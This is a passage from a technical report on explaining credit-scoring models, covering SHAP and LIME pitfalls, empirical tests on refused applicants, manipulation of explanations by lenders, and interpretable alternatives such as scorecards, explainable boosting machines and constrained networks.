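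$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2.$$

The applicant is $(1,1)$, so the model flags them. The reference is a borrower with low utilisation and a long history, $(0,0)$. Switching either input alone to the applicant's value leaves the output at 0, and then switching the other raises it to 1. Each input comes second in one of the two possible orders, so its average contribution is 0.5.

With a reference borrower who has low utilisation and a short history, $(0,1)$, switching utilisation raises the output from 0 to 1 in both orders, and history does not change.

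| Reference borrower | Contribution of utilisation | Contribution of history |
|---|---|---|
| Low utilisation, long history $(0,0)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Low utilisation, short history $(0,1)$ | 1 | 0 |
| High utilisation, long history $(1,0)$ | 0 | 1 |

A real reference group is a mixture of these rows, and SHAP averages over them. Suppose two banks use this same model and compare refused applicants with their own approved customers. At a bank with mostly young customers, 20% of the approved are $(0,0)$, 50% are $(0,1)$ and 30% are $(1,0)$, so utilisation gets 0.6 and history 0.4. At a bank with older customers, the shares are 20%, 20% and 60%, so utilisation gets 0.3 and history 0.7. The same applicant's main reason for refusal is therefore utilisation at the first bank and history at the second.

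Both banks' notices would be true, since the refusal needed both factors. A notice with two reasons would list them both. The reference group matters more when a lender has to pick four reasons from several hundred inputs.

A scorecard's reasons also depend on the comparison group, but in a simpler way. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee derive

$$\phi_j=w_j\,\big(x_j-E[x_j]\big),$$

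which is the same kind of subtraction that the commentary on Regulation B describes. If the group's average history changes, only history's contribution changes. In the product model, changing the reference borrower's history from long to short doubled the contribution of utilisation. A validator can check a scorecard's reasons one factor at a time, but has to check a network's reasons together.

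LIME and counterfactuals have similar problems. If the two inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, LIME's best linear fit very close to the applicant is $x_1+x_2-1$. This fit gives 0.80 at $(0.9,0.9)$, where the true output is 0.81, but it gives −1 at $(0,0)$, which makes no sense as a risk. Both coefficients fall from 1 to 0.5 if the neighbourhood covers the whole range evenly. A counterfactual search finds two equally small changes, lower utilisation or a longer history, and the model gives no reason to prefer either. The lender should probably offer the first, because the applicant can pay down a card this month.

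### A test on 3,000 refused applicants

The fullest public test of how much such ambiguity matters in real lending is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), a study by Blattner and Spiess with FinRegLab. They used credit bureau records of more than 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 or 2012. A logistic regression and a small neural network each used 44 inputs, while a gradient-boosted model and a larger network used all 652.

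The researchers then sampled 3,000 applicants whom the boosted model would have refused because it estimated their risk of default at above 10%. Five technology companies each supplied four reasons for every refusal, and the researchers generated four more sets of reasons with open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

Nobody knows the true reasons for a network's refusal, so Blattner and Spiess used two indirect checks. First, they found the applicant who most resembled the refused one on the four named factors. If the model accepted that applicant, something else must have mattered. Second, they adjusted the four factors in the refused applicant's favour where they could and recorded the change in estimated risk. They repeated both checks with four factors picked at random.

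| | Logistic regression | Complex models (boosted trees and large network) |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes accepted: SHAP | 9% | 4% |
| Look-alikes accepted: LIME | 18% | 28% |
| Look-alikes accepted: random factors | 27% | 33% |
| Change in estimated risk: SHAP | −7 points | −4 points |
| Change in estimated risk: LIME | −12 points | +1 point |
| Reasons shared by two SHAP tools, out of four | 2.4 | 1.8 |
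| Reasons shared by two LIME tools, out of four | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The SHAP figures are for the four tools that named the inputs that most raised the applicant's risk. On the look-alike check, these tools did at least as well on the complex models as on the logistic regression. Two other SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their effect, regardless of direction, and the worse of them let through 24% of look-alikes on the complex models. A lender using such a tool could list a factor that had helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. LIME did adequately on the regression but little better than random on the complex models, perhaps because a straight line fits them badly.

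Even the best tools identified factors that had only a small effect on the complex models' predictions. Changing the four factors while holding the other inputs fixed would have led to approval for at most 15% of the refused applicants. Many of those other inputs were closely correlated with the four. Blattner and Spiess conclude that lenders should read each named factor together with its correlates rather than assume that it acts alone.

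The lower agreement between SHAP tools arises partly because they describe related inputs at different levels of detail. One tool may list the change in all of an applicant's balances, while another lists the change in their store card balances. When the researchers grouped the inputs into 14 broader categories, the number of reasons that two SHAP tools shared on the complex models rose from 1.8 to 2.25 on average, but the reasons became less specific.

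The companies did much worse when Blattner and Spiess asked them to find each applicant a route to approval within a year. For the logistic regression, they proposed eight changes on average, after which the model would have approved 80% of the applicants. For the large network, they proposed 137 changes, and it would still have approved only 27%. Of those 137 changes, 43% were outside the range seen in a year of data. However, many of the applicants were so far from the threshold that no modest change would have helped. The result matters more in Europe, where a counterfactual may form part of the explanation, than in the United States, where the law does not require a route to approval.

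The credit bureau hid the names of some of the study's inputs, so nobody could turn the factors into the reason codes that applicants read. The checks compare each tool with random or correlated factors and cannot confirm that it found the true causes. The main results also pool the large network with the boosted trees. Even so, they weaken the premise that tools cannot close the gap. At finding four factors behind a refusal, a well-chosen SHAP tool worked about as well on complex models as on a regression, though a poorly chosen tool did far more harm.

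### Unstable and conflicting explanations

Lenders would like similar applicants to receive similar reasons. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis, 2018) compared LIME and SHAP on two simple classifiers with two made-up inputs. Both tools gave stable explanations for a linear model, but for a two-layer neural network the explanations varied significantly between nearby points.

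Some of this variation may accurately reflect the model. In the product model, utilisation matters a great deal for someone with a short history and not at all for someone with a long one, so two applicants on either side of the boundary should get different reasons. LIME's random sampling is a worse source of variation. LIME draws new altered copies on every run, so the same applicant can get different explanations from the same model, as *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) describes. A lender can fix the random seed to make the explanation repeatable, but a different seed might have produced a different explanation. SHAP is also sensitive to sampling, as well as to correlated inputs and shifts in the data.

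In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (August 2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a credit model they had trained on a public data set of 32,581 loan applications. The model combined four boosted-tree models with a neural network. Across the applicants they examined, eight of the ten most important inputs were the same under both tools, but their order differed. LIME's top input, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. A validator who wants to know roughly what the model uses could accept this, but it is a bigger problem for a lender choosing four reasons for a notice, because the order determines which inputs are listed.

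The direction of an effect also differed between applicants. Income raised the estimated risk of about half the applicants and lowered it for the rest. Pratama and Tseng think some of this is a real interaction between income and loan size, since the same income can be ample for a small loan and inadequate for a large one. Even so, a bank cannot describe the effect of income in one sentence, as it could with a scorecard.

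SHAP can also leave out something the applicant ought to know. In the same model, a previous default ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs because the internal grade assigned to each loan already reflected it. A notice based on SHAP would name the grade and omit the default, which would mislead the applicant about the decision even though it described the model accurately. The notice might also be unlawful, because Regulation B does not accept a lender's internal standards as a reason. The lender would have to trace the grade back to the factors that produced it.

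### When a language model writes the reasons

SHAP produces a list of numbers, which few applicants could use. Some developers therefore have a language model turn the list into an explanation in plain English. Pratama and Tseng built such a system. They gave the language model only the main factors and some facts about the case, and instructed it to describe how those factors changed the risk.

In one reported case, an applicant aged 34 with an income of $92,000 wanted to borrow the same amount for a venture, and the credit model estimated a 94% risk of default. The size of the loan was by far the largest factor, but the generated explanation omitted it. Instead, it listed the applicant's age, income and purpose as reasons for the high risk, although all three had lowered the estimate. The explanation read well, and a busy loan officer would probably have approved the text.

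One case cannot show how often this happens. The language model was Microsoft's phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters and is far weaker than those available in 2026. A current model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the output of any model should still be checked. Pratama and Tseng recommend checking automatically that every factor in the text was on the list supplied, that the text gives each factor's direction correctly, and that it mentions the largest factor. If a text fails, the lender should fall back on a fixed template. For American notices, a lender could use the template from the start and lose little, since the law requires only a few specific phrases.

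### When the lender has a reason to mislead

These tests assume that the lender wants an accurate explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this is often untrue. A bank that refuses a loan would rather give reasons the applicant cannot contest, and post hoc tools let it choose among many plausible explanations. The paper contrasts this with cooperative settings, such as debugging, where everyone involved wants to know what the model is doing.

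The evidence here comes from experiments on small public data sets. Four attribution methods gave markedly different explanations of one person's prediction from one boosted-tree model. On a German credit data set with 20 inputs, each person had more than 100 different counterfactuals. A linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions about diabetes, yet SHAP explained them differently even where they agreed. Two models can reach the same prediction in different ways, so their explanations can reasonably differ. But a lender with two equally accurate models could pick the one whose explanations are more convenient.

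A dishonest lender can hide a factor most easily through the choice of reference group. Suppose a network counts an applicant's district against them, and the lender compares each refused applicant only with approved applicants from the same district. The district never differs, so SHAP gives it a contribution of exactly zero and no notice mentions it. The same comparison would keep the district out of a scorecard's notices, but anyone with access to the scorecard's table could still see the row for the district. American lenders would struggle to defend such a comparison, because neither of the comparison groups in the commentary on Regulation B is limited to applicants from the same district.

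A lender could also design the model itself to produce misleading explanations. SHAP and LIME run the model on artificial records, many of which look unlike any real applicant. If the model can detect these records and give unbiased outputs for them, the explanations will show no bias even when it discriminates against real applicants. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* cites earlier work that disguised biased classifiers in this way.

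Bordt and colleagues advise an outside examiner to ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly. For example, an examiner with access to the network could change the district on a thousand applications and count how many decisions change. This is sound advice for a regulator or an auditor, but an applicant cannot follow it because they have only the lender's letter.

They also concede that the tools are useful where interests align, and that researchers can rule out some methods as unreasonable. They expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting. Their objection is therefore strongest against letting a lender explain its own network unchecked, and weaker when an outsider can audit the explanations.

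### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should not rely on post hoc explanations, because any explanation separate from the network must be wrong somewhere. Suppose a simple explanatory model agrees with the network about 90% of applicants. For the other 10%, it explains a decision the network did not make, and neither the applicants nor the loan officers can tell which cases those are. Rudin would have the lender use a model that people can understand from the start.

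The argument applies most directly to LIME, which builds a second model. SHAP's contributions add up to the network's actual output for the applicant, apart from any estimation error, so they cannot describe a different decision. A different objection to SHAP is that the way it divides the output into contributions depends on a reference group and on a rule for sharing out interactions.

Lenders can reply that the law does not require them to provide a copy of the model. An American notice must give the principal reasons, and a summary can leave out much without being false. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so an applicant could not use a complete account of a complex model. This seems a good answer to Rudin for notices, provided the reasons given are the principal ones.

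Explanations of individual decisions are less useful to validators and to supervisors who approve capital models. They need to know how a network will treat borrowers nobody has examined yet, and 3,000 accurate explanations cover only those 3,000 applicants. The tools can still help them find mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program classified about 94% of new messages correctly, but they found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with either subject. The collections-call date in the earlier example, which exists only for borrowers already in trouble, would probably also stand out in a SHAP ranking. A fault that affects only a few unusual borrowers would be much easier to miss.

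Another reply is that lenders can test their tools instead of taking the explanations on trust. Blattner and Spiess showed how to do this when nobody knows the true reasons. LIME's developers suggested reporting how closely the linear fit matches the model near each applicant, so that a lender could at least discard the bad fits. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that Alonso-Robisco and Carbó, who estimated the capital savings from machine learning, have shown how to compare the reliability of SHAP with that of permutation feature importance on credit models. Permutation feature importance shuffles one input among the borrowers and measures how much worse the model's predictions become.

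A lender could also run SHAP on its own scorecard, where each input's contribution can be calculated by subtraction. Matching results would show that the lender had set up the software correctly, but not that SHAP handles a network's interactions well. Such tests make it reasonable to trust a tool for a stated purpose, but they add to the validators' work.

Defenders of complex models also point out that simple models can mislead. Suppose a logistic regression includes both a borrower's card balance and their utilisation, which almost always rise and fall together. If both inputs are measured on the same scale, coefficients of 0.5 and 0 give nearly the same predictions as 0.25 and 0.25, or even 0.7 and −0.2. The last version appears to reward high utilisation. Which version the bank gets, and therefore which reasons it gives in its notices, may depend on a few hundred borrowers in the training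 data. Statisticians were using Shapley values to deal with correlated inputs in linear models before Lundberg and Lee applied them to machine learning. Blattner and Spiess note that lenders often group related inputs even when they explain a logistic regression.

Ribeiro and colleagues observed that if hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand it, even if they can inspect every weight. A regression with 652 inputs is explicitly parameterised, but an applicant would learn very little from its coefficients.

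These points count against careless regressions more than against scorecards. A developer who sees a negative weight on utilisation can drop one of the two inputs, refit the model and check that the sign now makes sense. A typical scorecard has few enough rows to check them all this way. A network's developer can prune inputs too, which would probably make the reasons more stable. But even a network with 15 inputs can combine them in ways that nobody wrote down, so the lender would still need a tool to find out which combinations it had learned.

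## Models that are interpretable by construction

A lender that decides before training which combinations of inputs a model may use has less to find out about the model afterwards. In *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, Sudjianto and Zhang (2021), who worked on model risk at the US bank Wells Fargo, list restrictions that make a model easier to interpret. Their list resembles what a validator would ask for: few inputs, separate effects that add up, smooth curves, effects that only rise or only fall where experts expect this, and few groups of borrowers with their own rules. A logistic regression satisfies nearly all of these restrictions. Each of the other methods relaxes some of them to fit the data better.

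### Scorecards and their bins

A scorecard can follow a curved relation because every bin has its own points. Suppose 9,500 past borrowers repaid and 500 defaulted, and the developer divides card utilisation into three bins:

| Card utilisation | Share of non-defaulters | Share of defaulters | Weight of evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 60% | 30% | ln 2 = 0.69 | 20 |
| 30% to 80% | 30% | 30% | ln 1 = 0 | 0 |
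| Over 80% | 10% | 40% | ln 0.25 = −1.39 | −40 |

The points follow from

$$\text{points}=\frac{20}{\ln 2}\times w\times\text{WoE},$$

where $w$ is the regression coefficient and 20 points double the odds of repayment. If utilisation is the only characteristic, the regression gives $w=1$. If the scorecard also counts late payments, which overlap with utilisation, the coefficient usually falls. At 0.7, the points become 14, 0 and −28.

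A validator can count the borrowers behind each bin, confirm that the points fall as utilisation rises, and move the cut-offs to see what changes. The lender finds the reasons for a refusal by subtracting the applicant's points from the comparison group's average.

Bins also make the score jump at their edges. A borrower at 81% utilisation gets 40 points fewer than one at 79%, which cuts the estimated odds of repayment to a quarter, but the same points as one at 100%. Narrower bins make the jumps smaller but hold fewer people. Suppose the developer adds a bin for borrowers far over their limits, and it holds 19 non-defaulters and 2 defaulters. Its weight of evidence is −0.69, a penalty of 20 points. If one of the two defaulters had repaid, the weight would be +0.05 and the penalty would vanish. Readers of the finished table can't see that the penalty depends on so few borrowers unless the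 developer prints the counts beside the points.

### Sparse integer scoring systems

Software can also choose the rows and points of a scorecard directly. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, name SLIM, RiskSLIM and FasterRisk among the methods that do this. With $y_i=1$ for a defaulter and $-1$ for a non-defaulter, RiskSLIM solves a problem of the form

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y_i\,\lambda\cdot x_i}\big)+C\,\|\lambda\|_0,\qquad \lambda_j\in\{-5,\dots,5\}.$$

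The first term penalises bad predictions, and $\|\lambda\|_0$ counts the rows with nonzero points. A larger $C$ gives a shorter scorecard. The optimisation is computationally difficult because 15 candidate rows with 11 possible values each allow about $4\times10^{15}$ scorecards.

Lumadjeng and colleagues instead simplify a formula that a computer has already fitted. In their example, the formula's weights are 1.4 for utilisation, 0.9 for months in employment and 0.4 for age. Scaling the largest to five points and rounding gives 5, 3 and 1. An applicant who has high utilisation and a short time in employment but is not young scores 8, which exceeds the threshold of 6. Anyone can check the sum, and the reasons for the decision are the conditions the applicant met.

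The drawback of this simplicity is that each input must become a yes-or-no condition. On a set of about 395,000 loans, splitting seven inputs at their medians lowered a measure of how well the model picks out defaulters from 0.885 to 0.329 out of 1. The drop would be smaller if a developer chose the cut-offs carefully.

The same scorecard shows how a short list of conditions makes problems easier to notice. Two of its seven conditions use total interest received and the size of the last payment, which are known only after a loan has begun, so it could not score a new applicant. It also adds a point towards default for high income. A validator would notice both problems within a minute, but could easily overlook them in the original formula with 42 inputs.

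### Additive models and the Explainable Boosting Machine

An additive model avoids cliffs by giving each input a curve. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which Nori and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in *InterpretML* (2019), learns the curves with boosted trees and adds surfaces for a chosen set $P$ of pairs:

$$g(E[Y\mid x])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(j,k)\in P}f_{jk}(x_j,x_k).$$

Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, describe the fitting in two stages:

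1. The algorithm fits a shallow tree to the current errors, using only the first input, and adds a small fraction of that tree to the input's curve. It recalculates the errors, moves to the second input, and keeps going round all the inputs in turn.
2. It then holds the curves fixed and looks for pairs. For each pair it cuts both inputs once, which makes four quadrants, fits a constant in each, and records how much the error falls. It fits surfaces only for the best pairs.

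Schwartz and colleagues note that the first stage can take as many as ten thousand rounds because the steps are so small. Small steps keep the order of the inputs from mattering much. Suppose two inputs are identical and each step removes a fraction $\eta$ of the remaining error. The input that goes first ends up with a share $1/(2-\eta)$ of the total effect, which is all of it when $\eta=1$ but only 50.3% when $\eta=0.01$.

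After training, the software adds up the trees for each input and each pair of inputs in the model, leaving one lookup table for each, so a validator can plot the whole model. A clerk could in principle calculate a score from the plots. The lender finds the reasons for a decision by subtracting values on the curves, as with a scorecard. For a pair, it can give the combination as the reason or split the effect between the two inputs by a stated rule.

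Surfaces for pairs are easy to misread because they show only what the curves have left over. In the earlier product model, which flags an applicant only for high utilisation ($x_1=1$) together with a short history ($x_2=1$), suppose the four types of borrower are equally common. Then

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14+\tfrac12\big(x_1-\tfrac12\big)+\tfrac12\big(x_2-\tfrac12\big)+\big(x_1-\tfrac12\big)\big(x_2-\tfrac12\big).$$

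For the safest borrower, $(0,0)$, the constant and the two curves sum to −¼, and the surface adds ¼ to bring the total to zero. Anyone who looked at the surface alone would think the model penalised people for low utilisation and a long history.

Schwartz and colleagues found a plot of this kind in an EBM they trained on loans from the Lending Club platform. According to the surface for loan size and income, people with small loans and high incomes were more likely to default than people with large loans and low incomes. The separate curves for the two inputs looked sensible. The researchers concluded that the interaction defied financial intuition, and showed that leaving out all the pairwise interactions barely reduced the model's performance. They may well have been right to drop it, but the surface might also have been a harmless correction to the two curves. A validator has to plot the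 curves and the surface together to find out.

EBMs can also contain terms for three inputs at once, and the standard overall plots leave these out, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out. A validator who relied on the plots would miss part of the model.

Flachaire, Hacheme and colleagues (2022), in *GAM(L)A*, keep the interactions simpler. Each input has a smooth curve $g_j$, but each pair enters as a plain product with one coefficient $\gamma_{jk}$, and an automatic selection procedure discards most pairs. The effect of a small rise in input $j$ is then

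$$g_j'(x_j)+\sum_{k\neq j}\gamma_{jk}\,x_k.$$

The effect of a small increase in card utilisation is the slope of its curve plus a fixed amount for each recent enquiry. A loan officer could explain that in a sentence, but the model would not capture an interaction that begins only at the fifth enquiry.

### Penalised logistic tree regression

Penalised logistic tree regression (PLTR) searches for such thresholds. Dumitrescu, Hué and colleagues (2022) designed it to split variables into ranges and combine them automatically, which credit modellers often do by hand before running a regression.

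The software first grows a tree with one split for each input, and a tree with two splits for each pair. Every tree becomes one or more yes-or-no conditions, such as "utilisation above 80%" or "utilisation at most 80% and more than four enquiries". A logistic regression then gives each condition $c_v(x)$ a coefficient $\theta_v$, subject to a penalty:

$$\min_{\theta}\ -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)+\lambda\sum_v\omega_v|\theta_v|.$$

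The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The weight $\omega_v$ is larger for conditions that looked weak in a preliminary fit, so these drop out first.

Suppose the second condition keeps a coefficient of 0.5. An applicant with 60% utilisation and six enquiries meets it, which multiplies the odds of default by $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$. The lender can copy the condition into a notice almost word for word. A validator can read the model as a list of conditions and test each one on new data.

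The list is hard to interpret because 87 inputs form 3,741 pairs, and many of the resulting conditions overlap. If two conditions apply to nearly the same borrowers, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and a slightly different sample could reverse the choice. A factor's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it does not matter. Utilisation might also appear in a dozen conditions, and the validator would then have to add up the coefficients to see its overall effect.

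### Boosted trees with a monotonic constraint

Some lenders want to use full gradient boosting but cannot accept a model that penalises applicants for responsible financial behaviour. A monotonic constraint prevents this.

Suppose a branch of a tree contains 1,420 self-employed borrowers, and the model estimates risk from their debt ratio, the share of income that goes on debt payments:

| Debt ratio | Borrowers | Defaults | Estimated risk, unconstrained | Estimated risk, constrained |
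|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 20 | 2 | 10% | 4.1% |
| 10% to 30% | 800 | 32 | 4% | 4.1% |
| 30% to 50% | 600 | 42 | 7% | 7% |

The unconstrained model rates an applicant with a debt ratio of 8% as much riskier than one with a ratio of 20%, because two of the 20 people in the lower-ratio group defaulted. If that group's true default rate were 4%, two or more defaults would still occur about one time in five. A lender that refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 8% would turn down the applicant with the lower ratio, who could then get approved by taking on more debt.

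Under the constraint, estimated risk cannot fall as the debt ratio rises. The algorithm therefore discards any split on the debt ratio that gives the low-debt side the higher risk. Here it cannot separate the first two groups, so they share the estimate $34/820\approx4.1\%$, and the applicant passes. The estimate for the other 800 borrowers barely changes.

Later splits could still undo this, so software such as XGBoost also limits them. After accepting a split, it uses the midpoint of the two estimates as a ceiling for every later leaf on the low-debt side and a floor for every later leaf on the high-debt side. Each tree's estimate therefore cannot fall as debt rises, and neither can the sum of those estimates.

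The constraint can be wrong, because people with almost no debt may be riskier if many of them have never borrowed and have no record of repaying. The developer could add a separate input for having no credit history, which would also make the reason given in the notice more accurate.

A monotonicity constraint on the debt ratio can also give false assurance, because its guarantee holds only when every other input stays the same. If the model also uses the number of open loans without a constraint, the trees can learn much the same reversal through that input, since people with few loans tend to have low debt ratios. A validator should examine related inputs together and test realistic changes, such as paying off a loan, which alters several inputs at once.

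A constrained ensemble still has hundreds of trees, so the lender needs a tool such as SHAP to find the reasons for a refusal. But the constraint makes the tool more dependable. Suppose SHAP compares an applicant with borrowers who all have higher debt ratios. Replacing their ratios with the applicant's lowers the estimated risk or leaves it unchanged, whatever the other inputs are, so the applicant's low debt ratio can never appear as a reason for refusal.

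### Hybrids of a scorecard and a correction

A lender that already has a scorecard can keep it and let a more flexible model correct its mistakes. Kanziga and colleagues train boosted trees on the difference between each borrower's outcome and the scorecard's estimate $p_{\text{LR}}(x)$. If $\hat r(x)$ is the correction that the trees predict, the combined estimate is

$$p(x)=p_{\text{LR}}(x)+\alpha(x)\,\hat r(x),$$

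limited to the range from 0 to 1. The weight $\alpha(x)$ is greatest when the scorecard's estimate is near 50%, where the scorecard is least certain.

The validators can read the scorecard as before and compare every decision with and without the correction. The lender must draw its reasons for a refusal from both the scorecard's points and the SHAP values for the trees. For example, if the scorecard estimates a 7% risk, the trees' correction adds 3 percentage points, and the limit is 8%, the applicant would have passed on the scorecard alone, so at least part of the reason for refusal lies in the trees.

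To measure how far each decision depends on the readable part, Kanziga and colleagues propose an interpretability ratio:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{p_{\text{LR}}(x)}{p_{\text{LR}}(x)+|\alpha(x)\,\hat r(x)|}.$$

Kanziga and colleagues call a prediction fully interpretable if the ratio is at least 0.9 and driven by machine learning if it is below 0.7. However, the label can depend on which outcome the model predicts. A borrower with a scorecard default estimate of 5% and a correction of 5 percentage points has a ratio of $0.05/0.10=0.5$. If the lender had modelled repayment instead, the same borrower would have a ratio of $0.95/1.00=0.95$, and the prediction would count as fully interpretable. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the ratio favours people with high estimates.

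This dependence matters for their most striking result. On survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, rural respondents were 18 percentage points more likely than urban ones to fall into the machine-learning region, and people with at most primary education were 32 points more likely than those with more schooling. The model predicted whether people had a bank account, not whether they defaulted. If rural and less educated people have accounts less often, their estimates are lower, and the formula gives them a lower ratio for the same correction. Part of the gap may therefore come from the ratio itself. Any lender with a hybrid still has reason to check whether people with the thinnest records get the worst explanations.

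A simpler safeguard is to cap the correction, as a bank can do with an add-on module in a capital model. If the trees can move an estimate by at most two percentage points, the scorecard alone determines the decision on every application whose scorecard estimate is more than two points from the limit.

### Neural networks with constraints

Developers can build most of these restrictions into a neural network too. To make a network monotonic, the simplest recipe is to allow no negative weights on any path from the constrained input to the output. In a network with one hidden layer, the effect of a small rise in input $j$ is

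$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}=\sum_i a_i\,\varphi'(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\,w_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to neuron $i$ and $a_i$ is that neuron's outgoing weight. If neither is ever negative and $\varphi$ never falls, every term is zero or positive. A validator can verify the constraint by checking the signs of the weights, which is a rare case where individual weights in a network are informative.

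If the activation function is ReLU, non-negative outgoing weights allow only curves that get steeper or stay straight. Such a network could not learn that the first two missed payments raise the risk sharply and the next five add little. An S-shaped activation such as tanh removes this limit.

Another way is to penalise wrong slopes during training, as the software for GAMI-Net does. For an input that should raise the output, the penalty is

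$$\max\left\{-\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_j},\,0\right\}.$$

Hu and colleagues describe this as a soft constraint, which makes the relation nearly monotonic. A penalty averaged over the training data would be weakest where there are few borrowers, and the problem arises in small groups like the 20 people with low debt ratios. The validator should check the slope across the whole range of the input, not only at past borrowers' values.

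GAMI-Net (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2020) is an additive model made of small neural networks. Each input has its own network, which represents a curve, and each chosen pair of inputs has a network that represents a surface. As in the EBM, the output is the sum of a constant and all the curves and surfaces. Validators and lenders can therefore use the model as they would an EBM, without looking at the weights.

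Training first fits all the curves and removes those that contribute little. It then fits surfaces for the most promising pairs, removes the weak ones, and finally adjusts the remaining curves and surfaces together. A pair is eligible only if at least one of its inputs has kept its own curve. This keeps the model simpler but rules out some real effects. If two inputs matter only in combination, as in the last term of the formula for $x_1x_2$, neither has a curve worth keeping, so the pair is ineligible.

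Yang and colleagues also tackle the problem that a curve and a surface can absorb parts of each other, which would let the same model appear in many different sets of plots. They add a penalty on the overlap between each curve $f_j$ and every surface $f_{jk}$ that involves its input:

$$\Omega(f_j,f_{jk})=\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_j(x_{ij})\,f_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik})\right|.$$

When the overlap is zero, the curve shows the input's entire average effect, and the surface shows only the rest. According to Hu and colleagues, the EBM lacks this step, which gives a validator another reason to be careful with its surfaces.

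### A ReLU network as a set of linear models

Even an unconstrained ReLU network has a structure that a person can write down. Each hidden neuron is either on, when its weighted sum is positive, or off, when its output is zero. As long as no neuron switches, the network is an ordinary linear formula. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, wrote software that extracts these formulas from a trained network. For one hidden layer, the formula is

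$$f(x)=W_2DW_1x+W_2Db_1+b_2,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off.

Take a network with two neurons that estimates the log-odds of default from utilisation $u$ and debt ratio $d$:

$$\eta=-3+2\max(0,\,u-0.3)+4\max(0,\,u+d-1).$$

| First neuron | Second neuron | Formula in that region |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | $-3$ |
| On | Off | $-3.6+2u$ |
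| Off | On | $-7+4u+4d$ |
| On | On | $-7.6+6u+4d$ |

An applicant with $u=0.8$ and $d=0.5$ is in the last region and has log-odds of −0.8, which corresponds to a risk of about 31%. The coefficients 6 and 4 are exact, whereas LIME could only estimate them.

These coefficients are still a poor source of reasons for a refusal. An approved borrower with $u=0.2$ and $d=0.3$ has log-odds of −3, which differs from this applicant's by 2.2. The applicant's coefficients would imply a difference of $6\times0.6+4\times0.2=4.4$, twice the real one, because the approved borrower is in a different region with a different formula. The coefficients describe the effect of a small change, and most refused applicants need a larger one.

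The number of regions grows very fast. A single layer of $n$ neurons with $d$ inputs can create at most

$$\sum_{j=0}^{\min(n,d)}\binom{n}{j}$$

regions. This is 4 for the example above, 1,024 for ten neurons and 15 inputs, and about $7\times10^{20}$ for 100 neurons and 20 inputs. Extra layers add more. Sudjianto and colleagues show a toy network with two inputs in which a layer of two neurons and a layer of four produce 22 regions, and they cite a result that with $L$ layers of $k$ neurons the number can grow in proportion to $k^{dL}$.

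Most of these regions contain no borrowers, and there cannot be more occupied regions than borrowers. Reading the model this way becomes useless when the typical occupied region holds only a handful of borrowers. Nobody can review 50,000 formulas, and a formula with 20 coefficients in a region with five borrowers has almost no data from that region to support it. Sudjianto and colleagues found that regions with a single borrower, or with only defaulters or only non-defaulters, were a critical problem in oversized networks.

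They merge neighbouring regions whose formulas are similar, which produces a simpler model that the bank has to validate separately. Another remedy is to keep the network small. Sudjianto and Zhang trained one with two layers of five neurons on 16,000 mortgages, a sample balanced so that half had defaulted. Ten neurons can produce at most 1,024 on-off patterns. Even so, the two researchers gave sparse networks of this type four stars out of four for explaining a single prediction but only two and a half for showing how the model behaves overall. The lower score matters more than the higher one to a validator, though it might not matter much for a notice to an applicant.

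### Where readability runs out

All of these methods become harder to read as they grow. An additive model with ten inputs and every pair of them has 10 curves and 45 surfaces. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) explains that the EBM does not drop inputs by itself, because it trains on each input in turn and so gives even an irrelevant one a curve. By default it also adds ten pairs, which would make 97 plots for the 87 inputs in the Lending Club data. A validator could look at every plot and still have little idea which borrowers the model treats badly.

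Developers usually simplify a model with too many inputs by removing some. Lumadjeng and colleagues cut their inputs from 42 to seven. Schwartz and colleagues ranked 87 inputs with SHAP and trained an EBM on the top ten. Both models predicted nearly as well as before. This supports using SHAP during development, even if the lender would not trust it for its notices.

How short a model needs to be depends on the reader. Lumadjeng and colleagues showed four versions of the same models to 14 people who worked in finance or risk and 20 AI researchers. Nearly all correctly said how a given factor changed the prediction. But the finance group most often preferred a verbal rule listing which factors should be high or low, while the researchers mostly preferred points or a count of conditions. The survey was small and asked about preferences, not real decisions, but it suggests that developers are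 poor judges of what validators will find readable.

Correlated inputs are a more serious problem, because a short model can have it too. Just as a regression can split its weight between card balance and utilisation in many ways, an additive model can have a hump in one curve and a matching dip in the other with hardly any effect on its predictions. Each plot would show an effect that does not exist. Correlation also blurs the line between curves and interactions. Suppose the truth is

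$$f=x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$$

and the two inputs nearly always have the same value. Then $x_1x_2$ is almost the same as $x_1^2$, and the model can represent the interaction as a bend in a curve.

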